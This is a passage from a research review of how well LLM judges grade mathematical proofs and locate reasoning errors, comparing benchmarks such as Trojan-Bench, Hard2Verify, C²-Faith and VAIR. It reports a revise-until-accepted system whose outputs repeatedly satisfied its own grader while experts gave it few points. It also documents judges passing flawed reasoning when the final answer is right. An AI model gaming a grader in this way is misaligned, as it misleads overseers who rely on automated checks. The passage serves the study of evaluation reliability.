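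| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | +1.83 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.81 |

No judge reached a weighted kappa of 0.70 even with the extra material, and none exceeded 0.53 without it. Small differences between judges mean little because the set has only 48 solutions, and GPT-5's kappa had a standard deviation of 0.06 when it graded the same set repeatedly.

The reference solution and marking scheme helped most of the stronger judges but made GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5-27B worse. Ospanov and colleagues found that smaller models often failed to follow the reference solution. They suggest that these models used the marking scheme as a checklist and awarded most of the points for each line when the proof merely resembled it. Consistent with this, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5-27B both overmarked by at least 1.5 points with the scheme and hardly at all without it.

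#### Repeated grading

A judge's sixteen attempts at grading a proof can be combined into one mark by majority vote or by taking the rounded average. If the judge gives 6 nine times and 2 seven times, the vote gives 6 and the average gives 4. When judges had the reference material, voting improved weighted kappa by about 5% on average over a single attempt. GPT-5 gained more than most, rising from 0.51 to 0.62, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 0.64 to 0.63.

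GPT-4o scored 0.06 whether it graded once or combined several grades by voting or averaging. It consistently gave about three points too many, and combining grades can't correct an error they all share. The experiments also used a low sampling temperature, which makes a model's attempts more alike and leaves less random error for voting to remove.

Ospanov and colleagues propose MABGrader, which uses repeated attempts differently. It treats grading as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each of the eight possible marks, from 0 to 7, is a machine. The model writes a justification for every mark and then, in a separate role, rates from 1 to 5 how fair a justified mark is. The method converts this rating to a reward between 0 and 1.

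After trying every mark once, MABGrader chooses the mark g with the highest value of

average reward of g + c√(2 ln t / N_g)

where t is the current round, N_g is the number of times the method has already tried g, and c controls how much it explores. The second term is a bonus for marks with few trials. Suppose a 5 earns a reward of 0.75 at first and a 4 earns 0.5, with every other mark lower. The method tries 5 again. If 5 now earns only 0.25, its average drops to 0.5, level with 4, and the bonus sends the next round to 4. More of the computation therefore goes to the marks that are hardest to separate.

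When judges voted over 16 attempts using the prompt from an earlier system, ProofGrader, weighted kappa was 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.41 for Qwen3.5-27B. MABGrader, with 16 rounds and the reference material, raised these to 0.63 and 0.57, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66. Gemini 3 Pro's overmarking fell from 1.33 points to 0.34, possibly because it had to argue for low marks as well as high ones. However, no judge reached a kappa of 0.70 with this method either, and MABGrader needs a reference solution and a marking scheme.

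The team also had Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 flawed proofs, criticising and revising each one until its errors seemed to match a target mark. Experts graded 50 of these proofs, and their marks agreed with the targets at a weighted kappa of 0.78. The generated errors were somewhat easier to grade than the hand-planted ones, with judges' weighted kappas averaging 0.07 higher on USAMO 2025 problems. Training Qwen3.5-27B on the synthetic proofs raised its weighted kappa from 0.36 to 0.47 when it had the reference material. Without that material, the trained model reached only 0.06.

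### Why other tests report much higher agreement

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automatic grader's average grades correlated strongly with experts'. The paper's benchmark, IMO-ProofBench, has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The grader, ProofAutoGrader, is Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted with a reference solution and grading guidelines. Across 14 models, the correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems, it was 0.87 on the advanced problems.

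The same team released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 expert-graded proofs for the advanced problems. The judge sees only the problem and the proof, and sorts the proof into one of four categories: correct (7 points), almost correct (4–6), partial (1–3) or incorrect (0). The categories are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best judge, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind ProofAutoGrader, was right 44.3% of the time.

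| Test | Given to the judge | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEDBench | Rubric | Pass or fail on single proofs | Best judge passed 38.0% of failed proofs |
| Trojan-Bench | Reference and marking scheme | Marks from 0 to 7 on single proofs | Weighted kappa up to 0.69 |
| Trojan-Bench | Neither | Marks from 0 to 7 on single proofs | Weighted kappa up to 0.53 |
| IMO-ProofBench | Reference and guidelines | Average grades of 14 models | Correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 |
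| IMO-GradingBench | Neither | Four categories on single proofs | Accuracy up to 54.0% |

A further experiment helps explain the gap between the last two rows. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal et al., 2026) compares Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on IMO-GradingBench with and without the reference solution. The reference raises accuracy from 44.3% to 59.4%, but the grader still puts about four in ten proofs in the wrong category.

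Averaging over 30 grades per model probably accounts for much of the rest. The models also differed in ability, with experts giving the weakest 2.9% of the available points and the strongest 65.7%. A fairly crude grader could put models that far apart in roughly the right order. Luong and colleagues recommend using ProofAutoGrader alongside human checks when the grade of a particular proof matters.

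Measured accuracy also depends on the grading scale. Merging the partial and incorrect categories raises ProofAutoGrader's accuracy with the reference solution from 59.4% to 73.5%. Many of its errors were therefore about whether a failed proof deserved partial credit, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the proof works.

The studies' headline figures differ much more than their estimates of how often a judge passes a proof that experts failed. Dang and colleagues count 6 or 7 points as a pass, and by that standard ProofAutoGrader passed 31.7% of the proofs that experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro passed a fairly similar share of failed university proofs, 38.0%, although the problems were different and it had no full reference solution.

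The difference between natural and planted errors is harder to assess, because results on Trojan-Bench and IMO-GradingBench are not directly comparable. The flawed proofs in Trojan-Bench are altered copies of the reference solutions, so a judge with the reference solution could look for places where the two texts differ. A model's own proof may take another route, and ProofAutoGrader was sometimes too harsh on correct but unconventional solutions. Planted errors should therefore be easier to catch. But Trojan-Bench also requires finer distinctions, because its target marks cover the scale from 0 to 7, whereas experts rarely gave the proofs in IMO-GradingBench between 2 and 5 points.

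### Better solvers and stricter prompts

The newest judge in these studies, DeepSeek-V4, dates from April 2026, and later models may do better. But a model that is better at solving problems isn't always better at grading proofs. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad earned 65.7% of the points on the advanced problems in IMO-ProofBench, while o3 earned 20.5%. When grading proofs of those same problems, Deep Think chose the right category slightly less often than o3 (50.2% against 54.0%), although its average error in points was a little smaller.

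A stricter prompt can make a judge less lenient, but it can also make the judge fail more proofs that experts passed. Dang and colleagues wrote a prompt that tells Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for gaps and presume that a proof is wrong. Without a reference solution, this grader passed only 17.2% of the proofs that experts had failed, but it also failed 26.1% of those they had passed, compared with 6.2% for ProofAutoGrader with the reference. Balanced accuracy was 78% for the strict grader and 81% for ProofAutoGrader, so the prompt mainly traded wrongly passed proofs for wrongly failed ones. That trade can be worthwhile in a system that keeps revising a proof until the grader accepts it, because a wrongly failed proof leads to another round of revision, while a wrongly passed one becomes the final answer.

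Such systems can also make leniency worse, because each revision is an attempt to satisfy the grader. Dang and colleagues describe a result from the IMO-ProofBench study in which a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro revised its proofs in response to its own grader. That grader gave the final proof full marks five times in a row on 28 of the 30 advanced problems, but human experts gave the system 24.8% of the available points.

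Dang and colleagues ran the system once themselves and found only one wrongly accepted proof, so the failure rate may vary a good deal between runs. The grader accepted that proof five times, even though the solver had written that it had not found a complete solution. Dang and colleagues trace failures of this kind to a loophole in the grader's prompt.

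## Can judges find the step where the reasoning goes wrong?

A judge can correctly fail a proof for the wrong reason. Step-level grading tests for this by making the judge locate the error. The tester splits the reasoning trace into numbered steps and asks for either a verdict on every step or the number of the first wrong step, where −1 usually means there is no error.

Most researchers split a trace into steps at blank lines, which can break a derivation or a piece of code in half. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) splits only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence.

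If every step gets a verdict, the tester also has to decide how to treat steps that build on an earlier error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts these steps as wrong too, because an olympiad proof earns full marks only if the whole argument holds.

### Scoring step-level grades

The usual score for finding the first error combines two accuracies, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* explains. If a is the share of flawed traces on which the judge names exactly the right step, and b is the share of sound traces that it passes, the score is their harmonic mean:

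balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed traces in which the judge locates the error, and the share of sound traces it passes. It is low if either accuracy is low, so a judge can't score well by flagging everything. Suppose a judge reports an error at step 3 of every trace. It flags all of 100 flawed traces and locates the error in the 15 that go wrong at step 3, but it passes none of 100 sound traces, so its balanced F1 is 0. A second judge flags only 85 of the flawed traces, but it identifies the right step in 60 and passes 80 of the sound ones, so its balanced F1 is 69%.

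When judges grade every step, researchers apply the same formula to steps instead of traces. These scores tend to be higher than scores for finding the first error, because a judge can miss that error and still get most of the steps right. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 scored 85.8 for grading every step and 69.7 for finding the first error.

### From PRM800K to Hard2Verify

Much of this work builds on PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels that OpenAI researchers released in 2023 for training process reward models. Labellers read model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems and marked each step as correct and useful (+1), neutral (0) or incorrect (−1). ProcessBench, released in December 2024, is a test set of 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiads. Human annotators marked the first error in each flawed solution. Wang and colleagues warn that a judge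 may remember the solution instead of checking the steps, because the problems had been public for years and most have a short answer.

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify to be a harder benchmark, using 80 problems from recent olympiads. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions in numbered steps. Annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. Each solution took 90 minutes to grade on average, then went through three rounds of review. The annotators marked 42% of the steps wrong, and the published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step.

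The team tested 29 graders. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading process reward model, had a balanced F1 of 78.3 for finding the first error on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Weak judges failed mostly by marking nearly every step correct, and Llama found the first error in only two of the 158 flawed solutions.

The process reward model's exact score is uncertain. Pandit and colleagues used 100 of the solutions to set its cut-off, and its published rates are consistent with a test on the other 100, of which only 18 were sound. The large drop still suggests a real weakness, though it has several possible causes. The problems are harder, the labels are stricter, and the solutions are on average more than two and a half times as long as ProcessBench's olympiad solutions.

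The better judges detected most flawed solutions but often named the wrong step. The table shows their results when they graded every step and their first "incorrect" verdict counted as the location of the error. The location figures were calculated from the published averages.

| Judge | Flawed solutions flagged | First error located exactly | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.7% | 67.7% | 14.3% |
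| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 51.3% | 19.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.7% | 51.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.9% | 24.1% | 2.4% |

The two strongest judges did worse when asked directly for the first error than when asked to grade every step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 was 52.5 with the direct question and 62.8 when it graded every step. Some weaker models did better with the direct question, so Pandit and colleagues recommend trying both prompts on each judge.

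#### Extra computation

Judges did better when they could reason for longer. gpt-oss-120B's score for grading every step rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. But a majority vote over as many as 16 quick attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than a single attempt. Pandit and colleagues suggest that many quick attempts can't replace a careful one because checking a proof is sequential.

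The voting rule may also be responsible. Wang and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120B three times on the same benchmark at its high reasoning setting. Each attempt flagged a little over half of the wrong steps, but often different ones, and a majority vote discards any step that only one attempt flagged. Voting gave a balanced F1 of 67.4, about the same as a single attempt. Counting a step as wrong if any attempt flagged it raised the score to 80.2 with only a small loss of precision, so the extra attempts did contain useful information, at least for this model.

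#### Models checking their own work

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to pass a correct step if they had written it themselves. Gemini passed 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's. Gemini also caught errors least often in its own solutions, but GPT-5 caught them least often in Gemini's solutions too, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot. All three models were best at catching Claude Sonnet 4's errors.

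Pandit and colleagues also report that the models graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, and take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. This is weak evidence, because a model that marked every one of its own steps as correct would be right about the same share it had written correctly.

### Planted errors in C²-Faith

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, tested whether judges could detect and locate errors planted at known steps. They selected 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human labellers had marked every step +1. The median solution had 13 steps. In each solution, they picked a step between 30% and 90% of the way through and had a language model rewrite it so that it looked plausible but no longer followed. For example, a rewritten step might say "subtract 19x" instead of "add 19x". They left the other steps unchanged.

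In the first experiment, the judge saw the steps up to and including the altered one and had to decide whether that last step followed. Every altered step was wrong, so a judge that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. To measure false alarms, Mittal and Arike ran the test again with the original steps. In the second experiment, the judge read the whole chain and had to name the faulty step or report that there was none. Mittal and Arike repeated this experiment with the unaltered chains.

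| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One step** | | | |
| Altered step flagged | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Original step flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| **Whole chain** | | | |
| Altered chain flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Altered step located exactly | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Sound chain flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 detected the largest share of errors in single steps, but it also flagged almost three in ten sound steps. o4-mini detected nearly as many errors with about a third of the false alarms.

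All three judges flagged between 40% and 55% of the sound whole chains. Longer texts give a judge more chances to object. If o4-mini wrongly flagged steps independently at its single-step rate of 10.4%, it would raise at least one false alarm in 76% of 13-step chains, so its whole-chain rate of 40.4% is lower than the single-step rate would suggest. Some of the flagged chains could also contain real errors that the PRM800K labellers missed. Even so, a developer who used one of these judges to filter out flawed solutions would discard a large share of good ones. Balanced F1 for the whole-chain task is about 64 for o4-mini, 53 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 51 for GPT-4.1.

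### Results with 2026 models

The three C²-Faith judges date from 2025, as do GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so all six are now old. Tests of newer models show very high accuracy on easier mathematics but much less progress on hard proofs.

For *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) needed a judge to find errors in thousands of solutions, and first tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 ProcessBench items. Claude located the first error exactly in 85 of 100 flawed solutions, came within one step in 94, and passed 97 of 100 sound ones. The items came from the two easier parts of ProcessBench, and the judge was given a reference solution and the final answer. The result supports using a strong judge under those conditions, but doesn't show how well it would do on an olympiad proof without a reference.

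On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5. Using the original prompt for grading every step, Wang and colleagues got a balanced F1 of 85.3 from GPT-5.4, against 85.8 for GPT-5. With their own prompt, which limits the judge to errors it can describe specifically, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. Opus 4.6 was usually right when it flagged a step, but it flagged only 62.5% of the wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1 in the original study, but with a different prompt, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's lower score doesn't mean the newer model is worse. On DeltaBench, a set of long reasoning traces from science, coding and general reasoning, Opus 4.6 scored only 58.4.

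*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges fail a proof for the right reason. Experts labelled 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems, and the judges gave a verdict on each proof and explained it. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each explanation with the experts' notes. Its assessments agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time.

| Judge | Valid proofs passed | Invalid proofs failed | Invalid proofs failed for the right reason |
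|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its explanation of the error was wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time. Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer invalid proofs, but when it did reject one, its explanation was nearly always right. All the figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a model had given conflicting verdicts across repeated attempts.

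### Why detection is easier than localisation

Part of the gap arises because researchers count any flag on a flawed trace as a detection, even if the judge objected to a sound step and missed the real error. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls this mistake "inaccurate step identification". Since the C²-Faith judges flagged so many sound chains, some of their detections were probably false alarms in chains that happened to contain an error. This would also help explain why their guesses at the error's location were too early, by 0.4 to 1.2 steps on average, since a judge that wrongly objects to step 4 doesn't go on to report the error at step 7.

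Errors that spread through a trace can instead lead a judge to pick a step that is too late. Suppose a solver gets a sign wrong in step 2 and arrives at a negative length in step 6. Step 2 may look reasonable on its own, but a negative length is obviously impossible. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes this as a gap between where an error becomes visible and where it began. C²-Faith largely leaves out this difficulty, because the steps after the altered one still come from the original solution. Judges may therefore pick later steps for natural errors than they did for these planted ones.

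The labels can also make judges look worse at localisation than they are. If a proof omits a case, there is no sentence to mark as wrong, so Pandit and colleagues told annotators to mark the proof's conclusion or, if the gap is in an intermediate argument, the step that states the incomplete result. A judge that flags the step where the solver divides the problem into cases has found the same flaw but gets no credit for localisation.

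The first error may not be the most important one. Kong and colleagues found that model-written proofs often contain a small slip before the mistake that invalidates the proof, so their experts marked recoverable errors separately from the first fatal one. If a benchmark labels only the first error, a judge that ignores a notation slip in step 2 and identifies a false lemma in step 5 would be marked wrong, although its answer is more useful than one that identifies the slip.

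An approximate location may be enough for someone who plans to read the flagged passage. When the C²-Faith judges flagged an altered chain, the step they chose was within two steps of the error 76–81% of the time. An automated system that deletes or rewrites the flagged step needs the exact location.

### Missing steps

Mittal and Arike also tested whether judges can detect missing steps. They randomly deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps from the same 450 solutions and had the judges score each chain's completeness from 0 to 4. For comparison, GPT-4.1 produced reference scores after being given the original solution and a list of the deleted steps. The table gives average scores.

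| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

The largest deletion removes six steps from a typical 13-step solution, yet the judges still scored such chains about 3 out of 4. Their scores fell as more steps were removed, but they were poor at telling which chains had lost more of the argument. At 70% deletion, the rank correlation with the reference was 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

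The size of the overmarking is uncertain because a language model produced the reference scores. Mittal and Arike also used only one prompt, and some of the deleted steps may have been routine algebra that a reader could supply.

Missing steps are probably harder to notice because they leave nothing to check. A wrong step usually conflicts with something else in the trace, and the judge can compare the two. After a deletion, every remaining sentence may be true, so the judge has to work out what the argument needs, notice that it is missing, and decide whether the gap matters. A judge that is good at mathematics may also fill in the missing inference as it reads. Even among wrong steps, o4-mini did better when there was something concrete to check, catching 95% of steps with a changed mathematical operator compared with 81% of those with more extensive rewording.

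Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, had four small open models judge solutions to school word problems, some with a required step deleted and others with an invented fact inserted. The models passed 78–99% of the solutions with a deleted step. The largest, Gemma 4 26B, flagged 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step, barely more than the 2.0% of intact solutions it flagged. The smaller models flagged both kinds of flaw at similarly low rates.

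Madiraju asked only whether the answer followed, so a judge could defensibly pass a solution whose missing step was easy to infer. A prompt that asks whether every necessary step is present might give better results. But the C²-Faith judges had to assess completeness and still gave high scores.

Stronger models also miss gaps in natural proofs. Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 wrongly passed in Kong and colleagues' error analysis, 25 had structural errors, meaning the argument was incomplete or referred incorrectly to an earlier step. That count depends partly on how many of the proofs it graded had structural errors, so it doesn't show that these errors are harder to catch than others.

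For some kinds of reasoning, software can check for gaps more reliably than LLM judges can. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to translate each step of a logic puzzle into formal notation. A theorem prover then checks whether the step follows from the premises it cites, so a step that needs an uncited premise fails. This method agreed with human annotators on about 98% of steps, compared with 77–87% for LLM judges that had a reference solution. It depends on an accurate translation, which is much easier for a logic puzzle than for an olympiad proof.

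## Does a correct answer hide bad reasoning from the judge?

A judge meant to grade reasoning can instead check the final answer and assume that a right answer came from sound steps. This usually gives the right verdict, because right answers and sound reasoning tend to go together. It fails when a trace reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this tendency as "fallacy oversight", one of nine biases of LLM judges.

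### Planted flaws with the right answer kept

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a dataset called VAIR (valid answer, invalid reasoning) to test for this. They started from school and competition mathematics problems with sound solutions, and introduced one of four flaws while keeping the right final answer:

- Circular reasoning: a language model rewrote the solution to assert the answer in academic-sounding language without calculating anything.
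- Missing premises: the solution uses information that the question no longer contains.
- Missing reasoning: the solution skips a step.
- Shuffled reasoning: the steps are in the wrong order.

VAIR has 1,001 of these solutions. Two control sets contain 861 solutions each, one with sound reasoning and right answers and the other with flawed reasoning and wrong answers. Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3 without a reference answer, and any grade below 3 counted as a fail.

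On the two control sets, the models gave full marks to 90.5–96.6% of the sound solutions and to no more than 2.6% of those with wrong answers. On VAIR, where every solution should fail, OpenAI's o1 failed only 25.2% of them, GPT-5 51.6% and DeepSeek-R1 53.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 78.9% and Claude Fable 5, the best judge, failed 83.4%.

Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 people online, who solved 80.8% of the problems they attempted and correctly graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers. People were therefore almost as good at grading these solutions as at solving problems, whereas the models solved nearly every problem but graded much less reliably. The two best models still correctly rejected a larger share of the flawed solutions than people did, although the comparison is loose because people saw only the easier, school-level problems. People also found this kind of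 solution the hardest to grade.

The control set with wrong answers also differs from VAIR in the type of flaw. Its solutions contain ordinary mistakes, such as bad arithmetic or the wrong formula, which may be easier to notice than VAIR's missing or misplaced steps. Some of the drop on VAIR could therefore come from the type of flaw rather than the correct answers.

### How the answer affects the verdict

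Sun and colleagues looked for an explanation in the judges' reasoning. For many solutions, the judge solved the problem itself and checked that the solution's answer matched its own. It then either missed the flaw or noticed something odd and excused it.

One problem asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives 25 miles as the answer without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek-R1 detected that the solution never mentioned the 15 miles, but gave it full marks on the assumption that the student must have used the figure "internally".

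It is hard to say how often judges behave like this. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified the judges' reasoning, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with a human only 73% of the time (Cohen's kappa of about 0.45) about whether the judge had solved the problem independently. For some closed models, it had only a summary of the reasoning to classify.

Solving the problem first is a sensible way for a judge to check an answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that it made judges better at rejecting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but worse when their own answer was wrong. However, a matching answer is weak evidence that the steps are sound. Answer-blind grading also doesn't guarantee that the judge grades the reasoning, because a judge that can solve the problem can produce its own reference answer.

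#### Evidence from inside the models

Sun and colleagues examined the internal activations of four open models that showed the same weakness. They trained a probe on these activations to distinguish sound solutions that the model had passed from flawed ones that it had failed. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe correctly classified 89% of new examples of these two kinds, but its accuracy fell below 50% on flawed solutions that the model had passed. With probes applied at successive points in the model's evaluation, the estimated probability that such a solution was valid rose from about 0.5 near the start to above 0.8 just before the verdict.

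Sun and colleagues conclude that the right answer overrides the model's representation of invalid reasoning. The probe may instead have learned to predict the model's verdict. That verdict was correct in every training example, so the probe could not have learned to distinguish whether a solution was valid from whether the model would pass it.

A further experiment tested the answer's effect more directly. The team took flawed solutions that a model had wrongly passed, increased the final answer by one, and recorded the model's activations where the answer appeared. They then inserted those activations while the model graded the original text. This changed the verdict from pass to fail in 52–86% of cases, depending on the model. Changing the answer in the text itself had a similar effect.

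The right answer clearly helps these solutions pass, but the experiment doesn't show that it hides the flaw. A solution with a wrong answer should fail anyway, and a judge can reject it without examining the steps. In one example, GPT-oss-20B passed an algebra solution made up of empty phrases such as "the rigorous application of tautological consistency". It failed the solution after the right answer was swapped for a wrong one, but cited a wrong coefficient in the answer as the reason.

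### Are shuffled and abbreviated steps errors?

Some of the flaws in VAIR are debatable. Putting true statements in a different order doesn't make any of them false, and most readers of the bike problem could supply the missing subtraction. GPT-5.4 gave full marks to a shuffled solution to a problem about watching a 52-hour television show, with the comment that the order was "not ideal" but involved no real logical flaw. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure to detect the error, though it could be a reasonable judgement about how much order matters.

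The judge's instructions weaken that defence. The main grading prompt includes an example of a shuffled solution that earns 1 out of 3 for "a significant error in reasoning". A judge that gives such a solution full marks is not following the rubric, even if its own standard is defensible. Gonzalez and colleagues found the same problem with rubrics for university proofs. However, the four open models in the probing experiments had a shorter prompt that did not mention order. Its instructions were to fail solutions with logical gaps, invalid steps or invented premises.

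The table shows how often three of those models failed each kind of flawed solution.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Missing premises | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |

On average across all four flaws, GPT-oss-20B rejected about 56% of the solutions and Qwen3-235B rejected 65%. For circular reasoning and missing premises alone, which are hard to defend, the averages rise to 81% and 87%. Much of the poor performance therefore comes from the other two flaws, which are more debatable, but even Qwen3-235B accepted more than a quarter of the solutions that relied on information missing from the question.

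The models may often detect shuffled steps without penalising them. A probe reading GPT-oss-20B's activations, trained on examples that included wrongly passed solutions, classified 84% of the shuffled solutions as invalid. The model itself gave a failing grade to only 22.8% of them. The probe did no better than the model on solutions with missing premises.

Process reward models have a similar weakness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers, and 49% of those with missing reasoning. Sun and colleagues suggest that the training labels may be partly responsible. Labels based on how often a model reaches the right answer from a given step can miss a gap in the reasoning, because a strong model may fill it in as it continues.

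Judges can do much better when errors are more obvious and the prompt describes what to look for. Mittal and Arike's judges flagged most chains that had a planted false step but still reached the right answer, though they also flagged many sound chains. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of ways in which flawed reasoning can reach a right answer. Its verdicts on which solutions had such flaws agreed well with those of human experts, with an F1 score of 0.90 (the harmonic mean of the share of its flags that were correct and the share of flawed solutions it caught). But the solutions came from a small model, so their flaws may have been fairly easy to spot.

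### What a reference answer adds

On harder problems, a judge often can't work out the answer itself, so supplying it could matter more. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a numbered solution to every question, giving 237 traces with natural errors.

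Annotators recorded whether the final answer was right and, separately, the first step that made a false claim. A false claim counted as an error even if the solver later corrected it, but an omitted derivation did not. Under this rule, the bike solution that failed in VAIR would probably pass.

In a pilot, agreement between annotators was 0.859 on whether a trace contained an error but only 0.434 on the exact step. Exploratory reasoning, in which the solver tries an approach and then abandons it, caused the most disagreement. For the full set, people and AI models labelled the traces separately, and adjudicators settled disagreements without knowing the source of each label. The final set contained 107 flawed traces. The human, AI and final labels all identified the same step in only 19 of them, so even an excellent judge would struggle to score highly on finding the exact step.

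Eight judges graded the traces with and without the true final answer. When the prompt included the answer, it also said the answer was known to be correct and warned that a trace could reach it through a false step. The table shows averages across the judges. The first two rows are calculated from published averages.

| | Without the answer | With the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed traces with wrong answers flagged (83 traces) | about 65% | about 95% |
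| Flawed traces with right answers flagged (24 traces) | about 52% | about 44% |
| Sound traces wrongly flagged (130 traces) | 34.5% | 24.3% |
| First error located exactly | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 63.7% | 79.6% |

Overall balanced accuracy rose by almost 16 points, but the judges showed no sign of improvement on flawed traces with right answers. They flagged 44% of these, down from 52%, though the drop could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from a 20-point drop to a 3-point gain. Among traces with right answers, balanced accuracy for telling flawed from sound barely changed, from 58.6% to 59.7%. The judges also raised fewer false alarms, so they had mainly become more willing to pass a trace whose answer matched.

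A rule that flags a trace only if its final answer is wrong has a balanced accuracy of 88.8% on this dataset. It catches all 83 flawed traces with wrong answers and none of the 24 with right answers, and it raises no false alarms. That is better than any of the eight judges scored without the answer, and better than their average with it. A judge that ignores the reasoning can therefore score well on a benchmark if most of the benchmark's flawed traces have wrong answers.

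Supplying the answer also made a weak judge look almost as good as a strong one. Without the answer, Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 52.8%, close to guessing, while Claude Fable 5 reached 84.4%. When given the answer, Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% of the flawed traces with wrong answers, and Claude Fable 5 flagged 98.8%.

The reference answer helped judges find the first error, but the share of flawed traces on which they flagged a later step instead also rose, from 20.9% to 34.7%. This would happen if judges worked backwards from a wrong conclusion and stopped at the first problem they found, though the experiment doesn't establish that they did.

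Yeadon and colleagues also had judges commit to a verdict before seeing the correct answer. Of the traces they had passed, the judges then flagged 93.8% of those with wrong answers, but only 18.0% of those with right answers and flawed reasoning. They also withdrew some correct flags when they saw that a trace's answer was right.

Judges were no more accurate when the conclusion was hidden. Their balanced accuracy was 61.4% when they saw one step at a time, with all later steps hidden, compared with 63.7% when they saw whole traces without a reference answer. Judging step by step also gave them more chances to raise false alarms, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the conclusion. Some researchers instead remove only the final answer from the trace.

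### False reference answers

Traces with right answers and traces with wrong answers may differ in other ways, such as how obvious their errors are. Yeadon and colleagues therefore tested seven of the judges by keeping each trace fixed and changing only the supplied answer.

The first experiment used 82 flawed traces with wrong answers. Judges were told that each trace's wrong answer was the known correct one. They flagged these traces 65.9 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they had no answer.

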